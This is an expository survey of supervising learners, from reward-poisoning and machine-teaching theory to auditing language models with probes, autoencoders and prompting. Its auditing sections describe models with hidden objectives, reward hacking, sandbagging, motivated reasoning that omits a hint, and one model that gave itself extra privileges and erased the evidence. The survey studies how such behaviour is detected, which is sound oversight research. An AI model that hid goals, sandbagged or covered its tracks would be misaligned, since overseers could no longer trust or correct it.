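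In another way the results are too optimistic, because they assume that a suitable reward always exists, however large it has to be. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens when the teacher can only give rewards between 0 and 1. Such a limit can matter, as the example of the dog that never learned to prefer fetching shows.

All four teachers see the same Q-table, so the differences between them come from what they can do. A supervisor that can observe the learner's internal state perfectly but can only set rewards may still need thousands of times as many attempts as one that can also decide what happens next.

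### What seeing the Q-table adds

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), compares rewards that depend on the learner's internal state with rewards that don't. It studies an attacker who tampers with a Q-learner's rewards, but the researchers note that the same mathematics covers a helpful teacher. At each step, the teacher can raise or lower the environment's reward by up to Δ. A non-adaptive teacher fixes the change for each state and action in advance, while an adaptive teacher also takes the learner's current Q-table into account.

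If Δ is too small, neither teacher can succeed. Without a teacher, each entry in the table would settle at some value. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that altered rewards can eventually hold an entry at most Δ/(1−γ) away from that value. They assume that the learner keeps trying everything and that its learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. To make a worse action overtake a better one, the teacher can raise one and lower the other, so it can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1−γ). If g is the largest gap it has to close, it will fail in the long run whenever

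Δ < (1−γ) g / 2

When Δ is larger than (1+γ)g/2, on the other hand, even fixed rewards will eventually work.

Suppose g is 0.8, as it was between barking and fetching. If γ is 0, both thresholds are 0.4. If γ is 0.9, the teacher always fails below 0.04 and can always succeed above 0.76, and the theorems don't determine what happens in between. The lower threshold is so much smaller because many small changes can add up when the learner gives weight to future rewards. A stricter limit depends on the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Below this limit, the learner ends up with exactly the policy it would have learned without a teacher. Reading the Q-table doesn't lower either limit, since both apply to any sequence of altered rewards.

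Above the thresholds, adapting can save a lot of time. Zhang, Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five states. The learner can step left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal on the right gives 1. The teacher wants the learner to go right everywhere except at the far left, where it should walk into the wall.

Fixed rewards that make "right" the best action in the middle of the row also keep the learner away from the wall at the left end, so it gets there only through a run of lucky exploration. An adaptive teacher can first reward steps to the left, then teach the learner what to do at the wall, and finally teach it to go right in the other states.

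In 1,000 trials of 100,000 steps each, a learner with fixed rewards lacked the wanted policy for an average of 9,430 steps. With a hand-designed adaptive method, the average was about 30. This comparison is not quite fair, because the fixed rewards could change the environment's rewards by up to 0.2 and the adaptive ones by up to 1. But in a further test, fixed rewards optimised by a computer search improved only a little as the limit on these changes rose from 0.1 to 1, while the best adaptive teacher got down to 13 steps. At a limit of 0.1, the adaptive teachers were no better than the fixed rewards. Seeing the Q-table helped only a teacher that could give large enough rewards to use it.

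The paper also proves an upper limit on how long its adaptive method takes. If the teacher cares about the learner's action in k states, the expected number of steps before the learner has the wanted policy for good is at most

kSAH/(1−ε) + A/(1−ε) × (A/ε)^k × D_ε

Here D_ε is the expected travel time, for a learner that explores at rate ε, between the two states that are hardest to connect. The bound assumes that Δ is too large for the teacher ever to reach. It also grows very quickly with k. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each additional state that the teacher cares about multiplies the second term by 20. On a grid where the learner can always walk back after a wrong turn, the total grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states, S, but only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of S. This result doesn't contradict the exponential growth in an environment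 like the peacock, because D_ε could itself be enormous there.

The abstract's claim that fixed rewards "require exponential steps" is stronger than what the paper proves. The theorem for fixed rewards gives only an exponential upper bound on the time they take, so they could be faster. The other evidence is a calculation and an experiment. In the calculation, a learner already goes right everywhere except at the wall, and with an exploration rate of 0.1, each extra state in the row multiplies its expected time to reach the left end by about 19. In the experiment, which used rows of 3 to 12 states and a limit of 2 for every teacher, the time for the best fixed rewards grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row, while the time for the adaptive methods grew linearly.

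The search that found those fixed rewards may have missed better ones. The same search method, when used to find adaptive rewards from scratch, never found any that taught all the wanted actions, even though the paper's hand-designed method could. It is still plausible that fixed rewards are exponentially slow on this row, because they can't first draw the learner left and then send it right, but the paper doesn't prove that every non-adaptive teacher is slow.

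A supervisor with external access can also do better than fixed rewards. A dog trainer could reward steps to the left until the dog reaches the wall and then change the rewards, without seeing a Q-table. Because the Q-learning rule is deterministic, a supervisor that knows the starting table, α and γ, and sees every step, can also calculate the current table. So the large gap in these experiments comes from adjusting the rewards as the learner changes, and reading the table is only one way to know when to adjust them.

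### Teachers that choose examples

A teacher of a learner that studies examples faces the same calculation. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, consider a student that corrects itself a little after every example, and a teacher that picks each example after checking the student's progress. Their "omniscient" teacher knows everything about the student, including its current weights w and its learning rate η. If w* are the weights that the teacher wants and w′ are the student's weights after the next example, then

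‖w′ − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η² T₁ − 2η T₂

The left side is the squared distance that remains. T₁ measures how difficult the example is, meaning how strongly the student reacts to it. T₂ measures how useful it is, meaning how far that reaction points towards w*. The teacher picks the example that minimises the right side.

Suppose a student is learning the slope of a line through the origin. Its current estimate is 5, the teacher's target is 2, and η is 0.1. After each example, the student lowers its estimate by η times its error times x. The example x = 1, with the correct answer 2, gives an error of 3 and moves the estimate only to 4.7. The example x = 3, with the correct answer 6, gives an error of 9 and moves the estimate to 2.3. For that example T₁ is 729 and T₂ is 81, so the squared distance from the target falls from 9 to 9 + 7.29 − 16.2, which is 0.09. The example x = 5 overshoots the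 target, moving the estimate to −2.5.

A teacher that keeps choosing x = 3 cuts the student's error to a tenth with each example, while one that keeps choosing x = 1 needs 22 examples for the same reduction. But the best example for this student can harm another that differs only in its learning rate. If η were 0.25, x = 3 would move the slope to −1.75, which is further from 2 than where the student started.

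Liu and colleagues prove that an omniscient teacher can make the student's error shrink exponentially with the number of examples, under suitable conditions on how the student measures its errors and how freely the teacher can make up examples. A weaker condition ensures only that the teacher is never slower than one that picks examples at random. The teacher should usually pick easier examples early on, when the student reacts strongly to everything, and harder ones as the student improves.

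A follow-up, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), hides the student's weights from the teacher but lets the teacher set exams. If the student answers with numbers, the teacher can work out the student's weights exactly. The teacher needs only one question for a student with one weight. Asked about x = 1, the student above answers 5, which is its slope. If the student's weights correspond to d numbers in the teacher's description of the problem, the teacher needs d well-chosen questions. The teacher then builds a copy of the student and plans lessons for the copy. In some cases one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can calculate every later change, but in others the teacher has to repeat the exam at every step.

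Despite the title, this teacher still knows a lot about the inside of the student, including how the student measures its errors and which learning algorithm it uses. For simplicity, the paper also assumes that the teacher knows the learning rate, η, although the method doesn't strictly need it. In the slope example, the teacher could work out η from outside by asking the student about x = 1, teaching it the example (1, 2), and asking again. If the answer drops from 5 to 4.7, an error of 3 has produced a change of 0.3, so η is 0.1.

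The teacher learns much less from exams if the student answers only with a label, such as "yes" or "no". Doubling all of the student's weights would leave every label the same, so no number of questions can reveal their overall size. Liu and colleagues have to give the teacher that size separately, and even then the teacher can recover the weights only approximately. A dog choosing between barking and fetching also answers only with labels, so watching it doesn't reveal the gap between its entries for the two actions.

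### Learners that reward each other

The supervisor can be a learner too. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained agents that can reward each other. They used a game called Cleanup, in which agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would earn more if the others did it.

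During training, one agent became mostly a harvester and the other mostly a cleaner. Only the harvester ended up rewarding the other agent. To find out what it was rewarding, the researchers tested it at intervals with scripted partners. One partner cleaned successfully, and another fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. At three of these tests, after 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 rounds, the harvester gave significantly more rewards to the partner that cleaned successfully, so it had learned to reward the removal of waste and not just the attempt.

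To give a reward, the harvester only needs to see the game and what the other agents do. Learning whom to reward requires more access. A reward is worthwhile only if it changes what the other agent does later, so the harvester's method has to work out how the reward will affect that agent's learning. *D3C* (2020), a paper on a rival method, points out that each agent therefore needs every other agent's acting policy, reward-giving policy, and total return. This makes the harvester's method hard to use with many agents, or with agents that have different owners.

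The evidence that the payments were necessary is also mixed. Yang and colleagues report that ordinary learners without payments failed to reach the best joint result. *D3C* reports that a similar ordinary learner did reach it in the same simplified version of the game. Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to pay for the right thing, but it may not show that this game required payments.

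### Correcting a known bias

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a supervisor who can't change an agent's preferences and can only add rewards that outweigh them. In the paper's model, the best action is a number θ, which the agent sees and the supervisor doesn't. The agent has a bias b, so it prefers θ + b. Its own payoff for choosing action a is −(a − θ − b)², which falls faster the further the action is from θ + b.

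A supervisor that knows b can correct this with a simple reward. The general version allows the supervisor to have a bias w of its own, so that it wants θ + w:

r(a) = −2(b − w)a

The agent now maximises −(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

−2(a − θ − b) − 2(b − w) = 0

This gives a = θ + w, which is what the supervisor wants. For example, suppose an agent that orders supplies always wants three more boxes than the office needs, and the supervisor has no bias. A penalty of 6 per box corrects this. If the office needs 10 boxes, the agent's total payoff is −69 for ordering 10, −70 for 9 or 11, and −78 for the 13 it would otherwise choose. The same penalty works when the office needs 20 boxes, so the supervisor only has to know the size of the agent's bias, not how many boxes the office needs.

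But any mistake about the bias goes straight into the action. If the supervisor's estimate is b̂, the same calculation gives

a = θ + w + (b − b̂)

A supervisor that thinks the agent wants only two boxes too many will set a penalty of 4, and the agent will order 11. In Q-learning, a supervisor can safely make up for missing information with a bigger reward, but here a bigger reward pushes the agent too far in the other direction.

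The formula also shows how much a better estimate would help. Suppose an unbiased supervisor knows only that the agent wants either one box too many or five too many, with equal probability. Without any reward, the average squared error is (1 + 25)/2, or 13. If the supervisor corrects for the average bias of 3, the agent will always be off by 2, and the average squared error is 4. This remaining error is the variance of the bias, which the supervisor can reduce only by learning more about this particular agent. Bergemann and colleagues treat interpretability as a reduction in the supervisor's uncertainty about an agent's bias, and suggest that a monitor might learn the bias by reading the agent's written reasoning.

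A supervisor can sometimes learn a learner's biases from outside. Bergemann and colleagues describe two agents with opposing biases, where a known rule links one bias to the other. If the reward depends on the difference between the two agents' actions, that difference reveals both biases, and the reward can correct both at once. The remaining error can be as small as the supervisor likes. But the rule has to be exactly right, and the researchers say that real biases may not follow such a rule.

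Power over rewards can also be dangerous if the supervisor is biased. In the model, θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a monitor with a bias of 0.1 supervises an agent with a bias of 0.3. If the monitor can only approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action, it approves, and the human's loss is 0.3², or 0.09. If the monitor can set rewards, the loss falls to 0.1², or 0.01. But if the agent had no bias, approving it would cause no loss, while setting its rewards would introduce the monitor's own bias and cause a loss of 0.01.

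Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the monitor to a menu of rewards. If the monitor misreports the agent's bias, the reward it can set will sometimes lead the agent to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes even more. The monitor therefore does best to report honestly, as long as its own bias stays within a known limit.

The model assumes that the agent's preferences have an exact mathematical form and that the agent responds perfectly to any reward. The agent also never learns, so it would go back to ordering three boxes too many if the supervisor removed the penalty. By contrast, rewards change what a Q-learner prefers by changing the entries in its table.

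### How well people teach with rewards

People don't calculate perfectly, as the teachers in these theorems do. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, asked 749 people to train simulated dogs with rewards and punishments. Each dog started on the rightmost of four tiles, next to the door of its home. The participant had 40 steps to teach it to walk right from every tile, and an optimal teacher needs 11 on average. As in the row with the wall, the participant first had to lure the dog away from home so that it could learn what to do on the other tiles.

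All participants could see the dog's Q-table and current plan on a "brain scanner". As about half of them moved a slider to choose a reward, the display also previewed how that reward would change the table. The others saw the change only after giving the reward. Because everyone could see the learner's internals, the study can test whether adding a preview helps, but not whether seeing the internals does.

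Four of the dogs were standard Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.9 and different discount factors. The other two ignored future rewards. One added up all the rewards it had received for each action on each tile, and the other averaged them.

| Learner | Trained successfully, with preview | Trained successfully, without preview | Steps when successful, with preview | Steps when successful, without preview |
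|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Adds up rewards | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Averages rewards | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

The preview made no significant difference to how often people succeeded (p = 0.42), though it saved those who did succeed a step or two on average. The type of dog mattered much more. People succeeded about twice as often with a Q-learning dog that maximized only the immediate reward as with one that had a discount factor of 0.9.

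An optimal teacher would train all of the Q-learners equally fast. Chuang and colleagues prove this by showing that, whatever the learner's settings, some reward will move an action to any chosen place in its order of preference. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while the participants could only choose between −1 and 1. Some of the difficulty with far-sighted dogs may therefore come from the limit on rewards rather than from how people teach.

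Participants did respond to what the dogs were learning. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's rewards for the same action on the same tile and gave them to simulated dogs, none of the dogs learned the task. So the rewards worked only because people had changed them at the right time. Participants may have had more trouble planning the detour to the left than predicting the effect of a single reward, and a preview of the next change doesn't help with planning.

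Chuang and colleagues conclude that people find a learner easiest to teach when it has a discount factor of 0 and a high learning rate, because such a learner is predictable and reacts quickly. Comparing the four standard Q-learners can't confirm the benefit of a high learning rate, since all four had a rate of 0.9. The dog that averaged its rewards offers some evidence, because it is equivalent to a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate that falls from 1 to a half, then a third, and so on. People succeeded with it only about half as often as with the Q-learner that had the same discount factor and a constant learning rate of 0.9. The task requires teaching the dog to go left and then to do the opposite, and a dog that gives every past reward equal weight is slow to change its behavior.

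## What does reading a learner's internals add?

Reading a target's internals can reveal facts that its behaviour hasn't shown yet, such as the answer it is about to give or a word it has learned to hide. But a supervisor can often learn the same facts with well-chosen prompts, and in a comparison on 56 language models the best external tools beat every internal one. Internal readings have so far done little to explain why a target did something.

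### The goal inside a thermostat

A thermostat that controls a heater and an air conditioner illustrates the case for looking inside a learner. In a room at 18 degrees, it turns on the heater if it is set to 21 and the air conditioner if it is set to 16. The thermometer gives the same reading in both cases, so the difference in action must come from the setting stored inside the thermostat. Anyone who can read that setting knows where the temperature is heading before it changes.

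The same reasoning applies to any agent that reliably brings about some outcome. To tell which actions lead to the outcome, the agent needs information about it, and it must have this information when it chooses, before the outcome occurs. If the agent plans by simulating the results of several actions, the information is in whatever part of the agent scores those results. A supervisor that found and understood this part could stop the agent before it brought about the outcome.

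The argument shows that the information exists, but not that anyone can read it. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it warms until it opens a switch. The target temperature isn't stored as a number, but depends on the strip's shape and the switch's position. A Q-table doesn't contain a goal either, so a supervisor would have to work out from its entries where the learner will end up. In a neural network, the information could be spread over millions of weights. This may be why probes failed to find a goal in the toy agent from the first section, although transplanted weights could redirect it.

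An agent also needs information about outcomes it avoids. A dog that hides when its owner picks up the car keys has learned that the keys can mean a trip to the vet. So a supervisor that finds an outcome represented inside an agent still has to determine whether the agent is steering towards it or away from it. The argument doesn't cover outcomes the agent does neither with, such as the huge electricity bill a thermostat can run up without containing any information about it.

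### What a supervisor of a language model can see

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs it picks one. A supervisor may have some or all of the following:

| Access | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Outputs | What the model writes in response to a prompt |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to writing something else |
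| Written reasoning | The steps the model writes down before its answer |
| Activations | What the network computes at each token |
| Weights | Everything needed to run a copy, and so to get all of the above for any prompt |
| Training data | What the model had the chance to learn |

Output probabilities show how close the second choice was, which a supervisor could not learn from watching the dog. For example, a model might give "yes" a 51 per cent probability and "no" 49 per cent. A supervisor without access to the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times, so here the extra access mostly saves money.

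Some external methods need more control than a chat window allows. In prefilling, the supervisor writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The supervisor can also have the model write the user's next message, or remove the chat format and have it continue raw text. Researchers usually call these methods black-box because they use only text.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

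Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone who receives this text can read it like any other output, but it is also part of the computation, because the model takes in everything it has written so far when it produces the next token. A sum written in the third line can determine the answer in the tenth. Written reasoning is therefore somewhere between behaviour and internal state. It is an incomplete record of the computation, because much of what the network computes never appears as text.

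In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment researchers argue that models tend to reason in language people can understand because they first learned from human text. The team has invested heavily in monitoring this reasoning, but is also preparing for a time when monitoring may no longer be possible.

How much the text leaves out seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. The first used a probe on the model's activations. The second, "forced answering", made the model answer immediately. The third used a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

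On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate early on, well before the monitor could identify an answer. The models kept writing as if they were still undecided. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

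Forced answering needs little internal access. In this experiment it required interrupting the model and seeing the probabilities of the four possible answers. It also did much better than the monitor on the easier questions, so a supervisor could have learned much of what the probe revealed without reading any activations.

Written reasoning can also omit the reason for an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours option B. They called a model's reasoning motivated if the hint made it switch to the suggested option, and kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before the model had written anything detected motivated reasoning about as well as a monitor that read the whole text, and a probe applied at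 the end did better than the monitor.

That comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the monitor, GPT-5 nano, is a small model and the probes had trained on thousands of labelled examples. Mirtaheri and Belkin produced the labels by running each question with and without the hint, which a supervisor can do without internal access if it knows what the hint is. Timing also mattered, since another probe could recover the hinted option from activations at the beginning and end of the reasoning but was near chance in the middle.

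A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting only the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. If the answer is Anna but the reasoning mentions Ben first, the test is whether "Anna" can be read from the model's activations just before it writes "Ben". In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the name about to appear 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 per cent for guessing. A second probe, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent for guessing.

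Accuracy on the final answer was also near chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and rose to 85.7 per cent one token before. A supervisor with only this probe might mistake that rise for the moment of decision. But the pattern didn't hold with a different model, task and type of probe, where Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. So their result doesn't refute that of Boppana and colleagues, but it does show that a successful probe isn't enough to establish that a model has settled on an answer.

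### Searching for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret and another team tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training assigns reward. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it, and the game can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

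People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game repeatedly. An agent working alone found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Tools for reading activations and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

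Experiments with more varied secrets have been less favourable to internal tools. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained some models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, some to act on the user's gender while denying that they knew it, and some to follow a coded instruction without revealing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various tools. Prefilling the trained model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" led to correct guesses of the gender and the instruction over 90 per cent of the time. Internal tools helped too, but less. When the trained model was asked directly for the secret word, both internal and external tools mostly failed.

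Cywiński and colleagues' explanation for the weaker internal results shows another gap in the thermostat argument. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret, even though its weights do. Internal tools were more useful when the model was doing something that required the secret, such as giving hints.

Experiments can also easily make internal tools look better than they are. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models hiding the word and the gender had trained only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secret, which made the word in particular unrealistically easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

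In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts.

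Prefilling, writing the user's side of the conversation and continuing raw text made almost no difference to success when the investigator used these tools itself. When a second language model generated many varied prompts for them, success rose to between 51.6 and 58 per cent. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

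How well each tool worked depended on the model's secret. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labeled features, because it showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 by prefilling with generated prompts. Another type of model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped reveal this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator worked out the rest in at least 14 of 16 attempts.

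Some of the low scores reflect how the investigator used its tools. In two thirds of the attempts where it had the basic text-continuation tool, it never used it. Steering made some models more inclined to "confess", but they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. One model's secret was that it cheated on programming tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of their tools.

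### False alarms

The models in these games all had something to hide, so an auditor could not wrongly accuse an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. Two of its five models sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and the other three had harmless but odd habits. The auditors first spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes designed to detect deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models.

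In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance, mainly because they relied too much on transcripts and prompts. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than the external methods. But habits such as overusing double negatives also set off the probes in models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors had trouble deciding which readings to trust.

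Auditing is easier when a model doesn't try to hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual auditing methods on three models that openly sabotaged the company's work. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two innocent models.

### Turning activations into sentences

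A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. A natural language autoencoder instead describes activations in ordinary sentences. One network turns a list of activations into a description, and a second reconstructs the activations from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate, which favors descriptions that include the information needed to reconstruct the activations.

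Anthropic already uses such readings in its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the readings suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence. According to the readings, this was an attempt to avoid detection. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because deleting files can also be ordinary tidying up.

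Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the readings contain information that a model can't report itself. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text. But the far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. So a more capable external reader can sometimes replace internal access, but not if the target is already the most capable model available.

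The training method doesn't directly reward descriptions that help an auditor. In principle, the first network could do well by repeating the text that produced the activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tracked improved early in training, but some later declined even as the reconstructions got better. One ability that declined was naming the technique that Qwen3-8B might have used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out its work. The descriptions also contain many false claims. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing this throughout training made them vague.

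Describing the activations at every token of a long conversation also takes too much computation. Averaging the activations over neighbouring tokens reduces the number of descriptions needed, but it can hide a signal that appears at only one token. Averaging made the secret word harder to find, because the word was easiest to read at the start of the model's reply, but it helped with finding fabricated facts, because the signs of fabrication extended over a whole passage.

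*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the worry that these tools just rewrite nearby text. The test used three copies of each of four base models, with each copy concealing the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The autoencoders' descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of tokens. All three copies of a model received the same user message, so a tool that only reconstructed that message could not have determined each copy's word. The autoencoders had been trained on the original models and worked on the copies without further training.

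### Readings that don't identify causes

Suppose a supervisor wants to know why a model made a mistake. Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program with the function randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When researchers renamed max and min to a and b, it misstated the range in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

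Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of such experiments and used some to test internal tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Sometimes Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

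The tools sometimes helped. On the randomNum problem, a description mentioned generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other readings were misleading or missed the point, which cancelled out the gains. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript. For changes that affected the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated in only 0.6 per cent of cases that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

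This may be a limit of activations as well as of the tools. Activations record what the network computed on one prompt, but a causal claim is about what it would have done on another. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

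A supervisor with external access can settle many such questions by changing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues ran complete investigations of 5 to 15 experiments for about one or two dollars each. They only let the tools read activations, because an investigator that could alter the prompt or steer the model could have run something close to the experiment itself.

Most behaviours in this test were simple, and company audits deal with more complicated ones. Auditors also often want to know how a model represented its own action, for example whether it treated bypassing a permission as legitimate. No other method provides direct evidence of this. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, finding that the model treated the bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have gone ahead had it treated the bypass as illegitimate. They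 recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive, and stating separately what an auditor could have learned from the transcript.

### Inferring rewards from internal states

The inverse reinforcement learning described earlier infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose using the agent's neural states as well, mainly with humans in mind. Processes in the brain or network produce behaviour, so observing them might give a better account of what the agent wants. Mitelut and colleagues also want to find out how accurately such methods could predict people's behaviour, because accurate prediction could itself be a risk. The proposal is a few paragraphs long and includes no experiment.

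A supervisor could in principle use neural states to distinguish agents that behave identically, such as the dog that loves fetching and the one that hates it but plans badly, but it would still have to know which signal represents reward. Training a probe to find that signal requires examples labelled with how rewarding each experience was. If the supervisor infers those labels from behaviour, it needs the same assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and any mistake in them would carry over to the probe.

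### What outside auditors get to see

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need a model's weights, activations and gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) offers one method for such an audit, which uses steering to test a model for bias. This method often found substantial bias where a test that varied the prompts found little. A different way of varying the prompts then confirmed the bias, so an external test could detect it even though the first one had missed it.

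Outside auditors mostly work without internal access. Cywiński and colleagues reported in 2025 that such auditors could generally only query models before release, and Charnock and colleagues found much the same in 2026. A company could give auditors more access without sharing weights or activations, for example by letting them control the text format, which the most successful tools in *AuditBench* required. Auditors limited to queries also can't search the training data, and training data search was one of the two kinds of tool that mattered most when Anthropic's agents looked for the hidden objective.

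## What happens when a supervisor changes the learner's state directly?

A supervisor that can write to a learner's internal state can change its behaviour immediately, without giving it any new experience. In a Q-table, this means changing a single number. In a neural network, the supervisor first has to find where the network represents the thing it wants to change, and the edit usually changes other things too. With language models, a well-written prompt has often worked as well as an edit and done less damage.

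Suppose the simulated dog is at the last step of an episode, with an entry of 1.0 for barking and 0.2 for fetching. If the learning rate is 0.01 and every fetch earns a treat worth 2, the dog has to fetch 59 times before the entry for fetching is higher than the one for barking. A supervisor with write access can make it higher in one edit by changing it to 1.1.

The number the supervisor writes sets what the learner currently expects, but later experience can change it. If fetching earns no reward, the entry falls a little with every fetch. After ten fetches it is below 1.0, and the dog goes back to barking. The supervisor can prevent this by switching off learning or by also controlling the rewards.

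A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so it has no separate entry for "fetching in the garden". Suppose the dog's value for fetching is w₁ if it sees a ball, plus w₂ if it is outdoors, and that w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0. The supervisor wants to raise the value of fetching a ball outdoors from 2 to 5. Adding 3 to w₁ also raises the value of fetching a ball indoors. Adding 3 to w₂ also raises the value of fetching outdoors when there is no ball. No choice of the two weights changes only the case the supervisor wants to change. Real networks have billions of weights and can separate cases much better, but the supervisor has to find out which weights do what.

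### Steering, step by step

Steering changes a network's activations while it runs and leaves the weights as they are. Suppose a supervisor wants a language model to flatter its users less. It collects answers that flatter and answers that don't, runs both sets through the model, and saves the activations at one layer. Then it averages each set and takes the difference:

v = (average with flattery) − (average without flattery)

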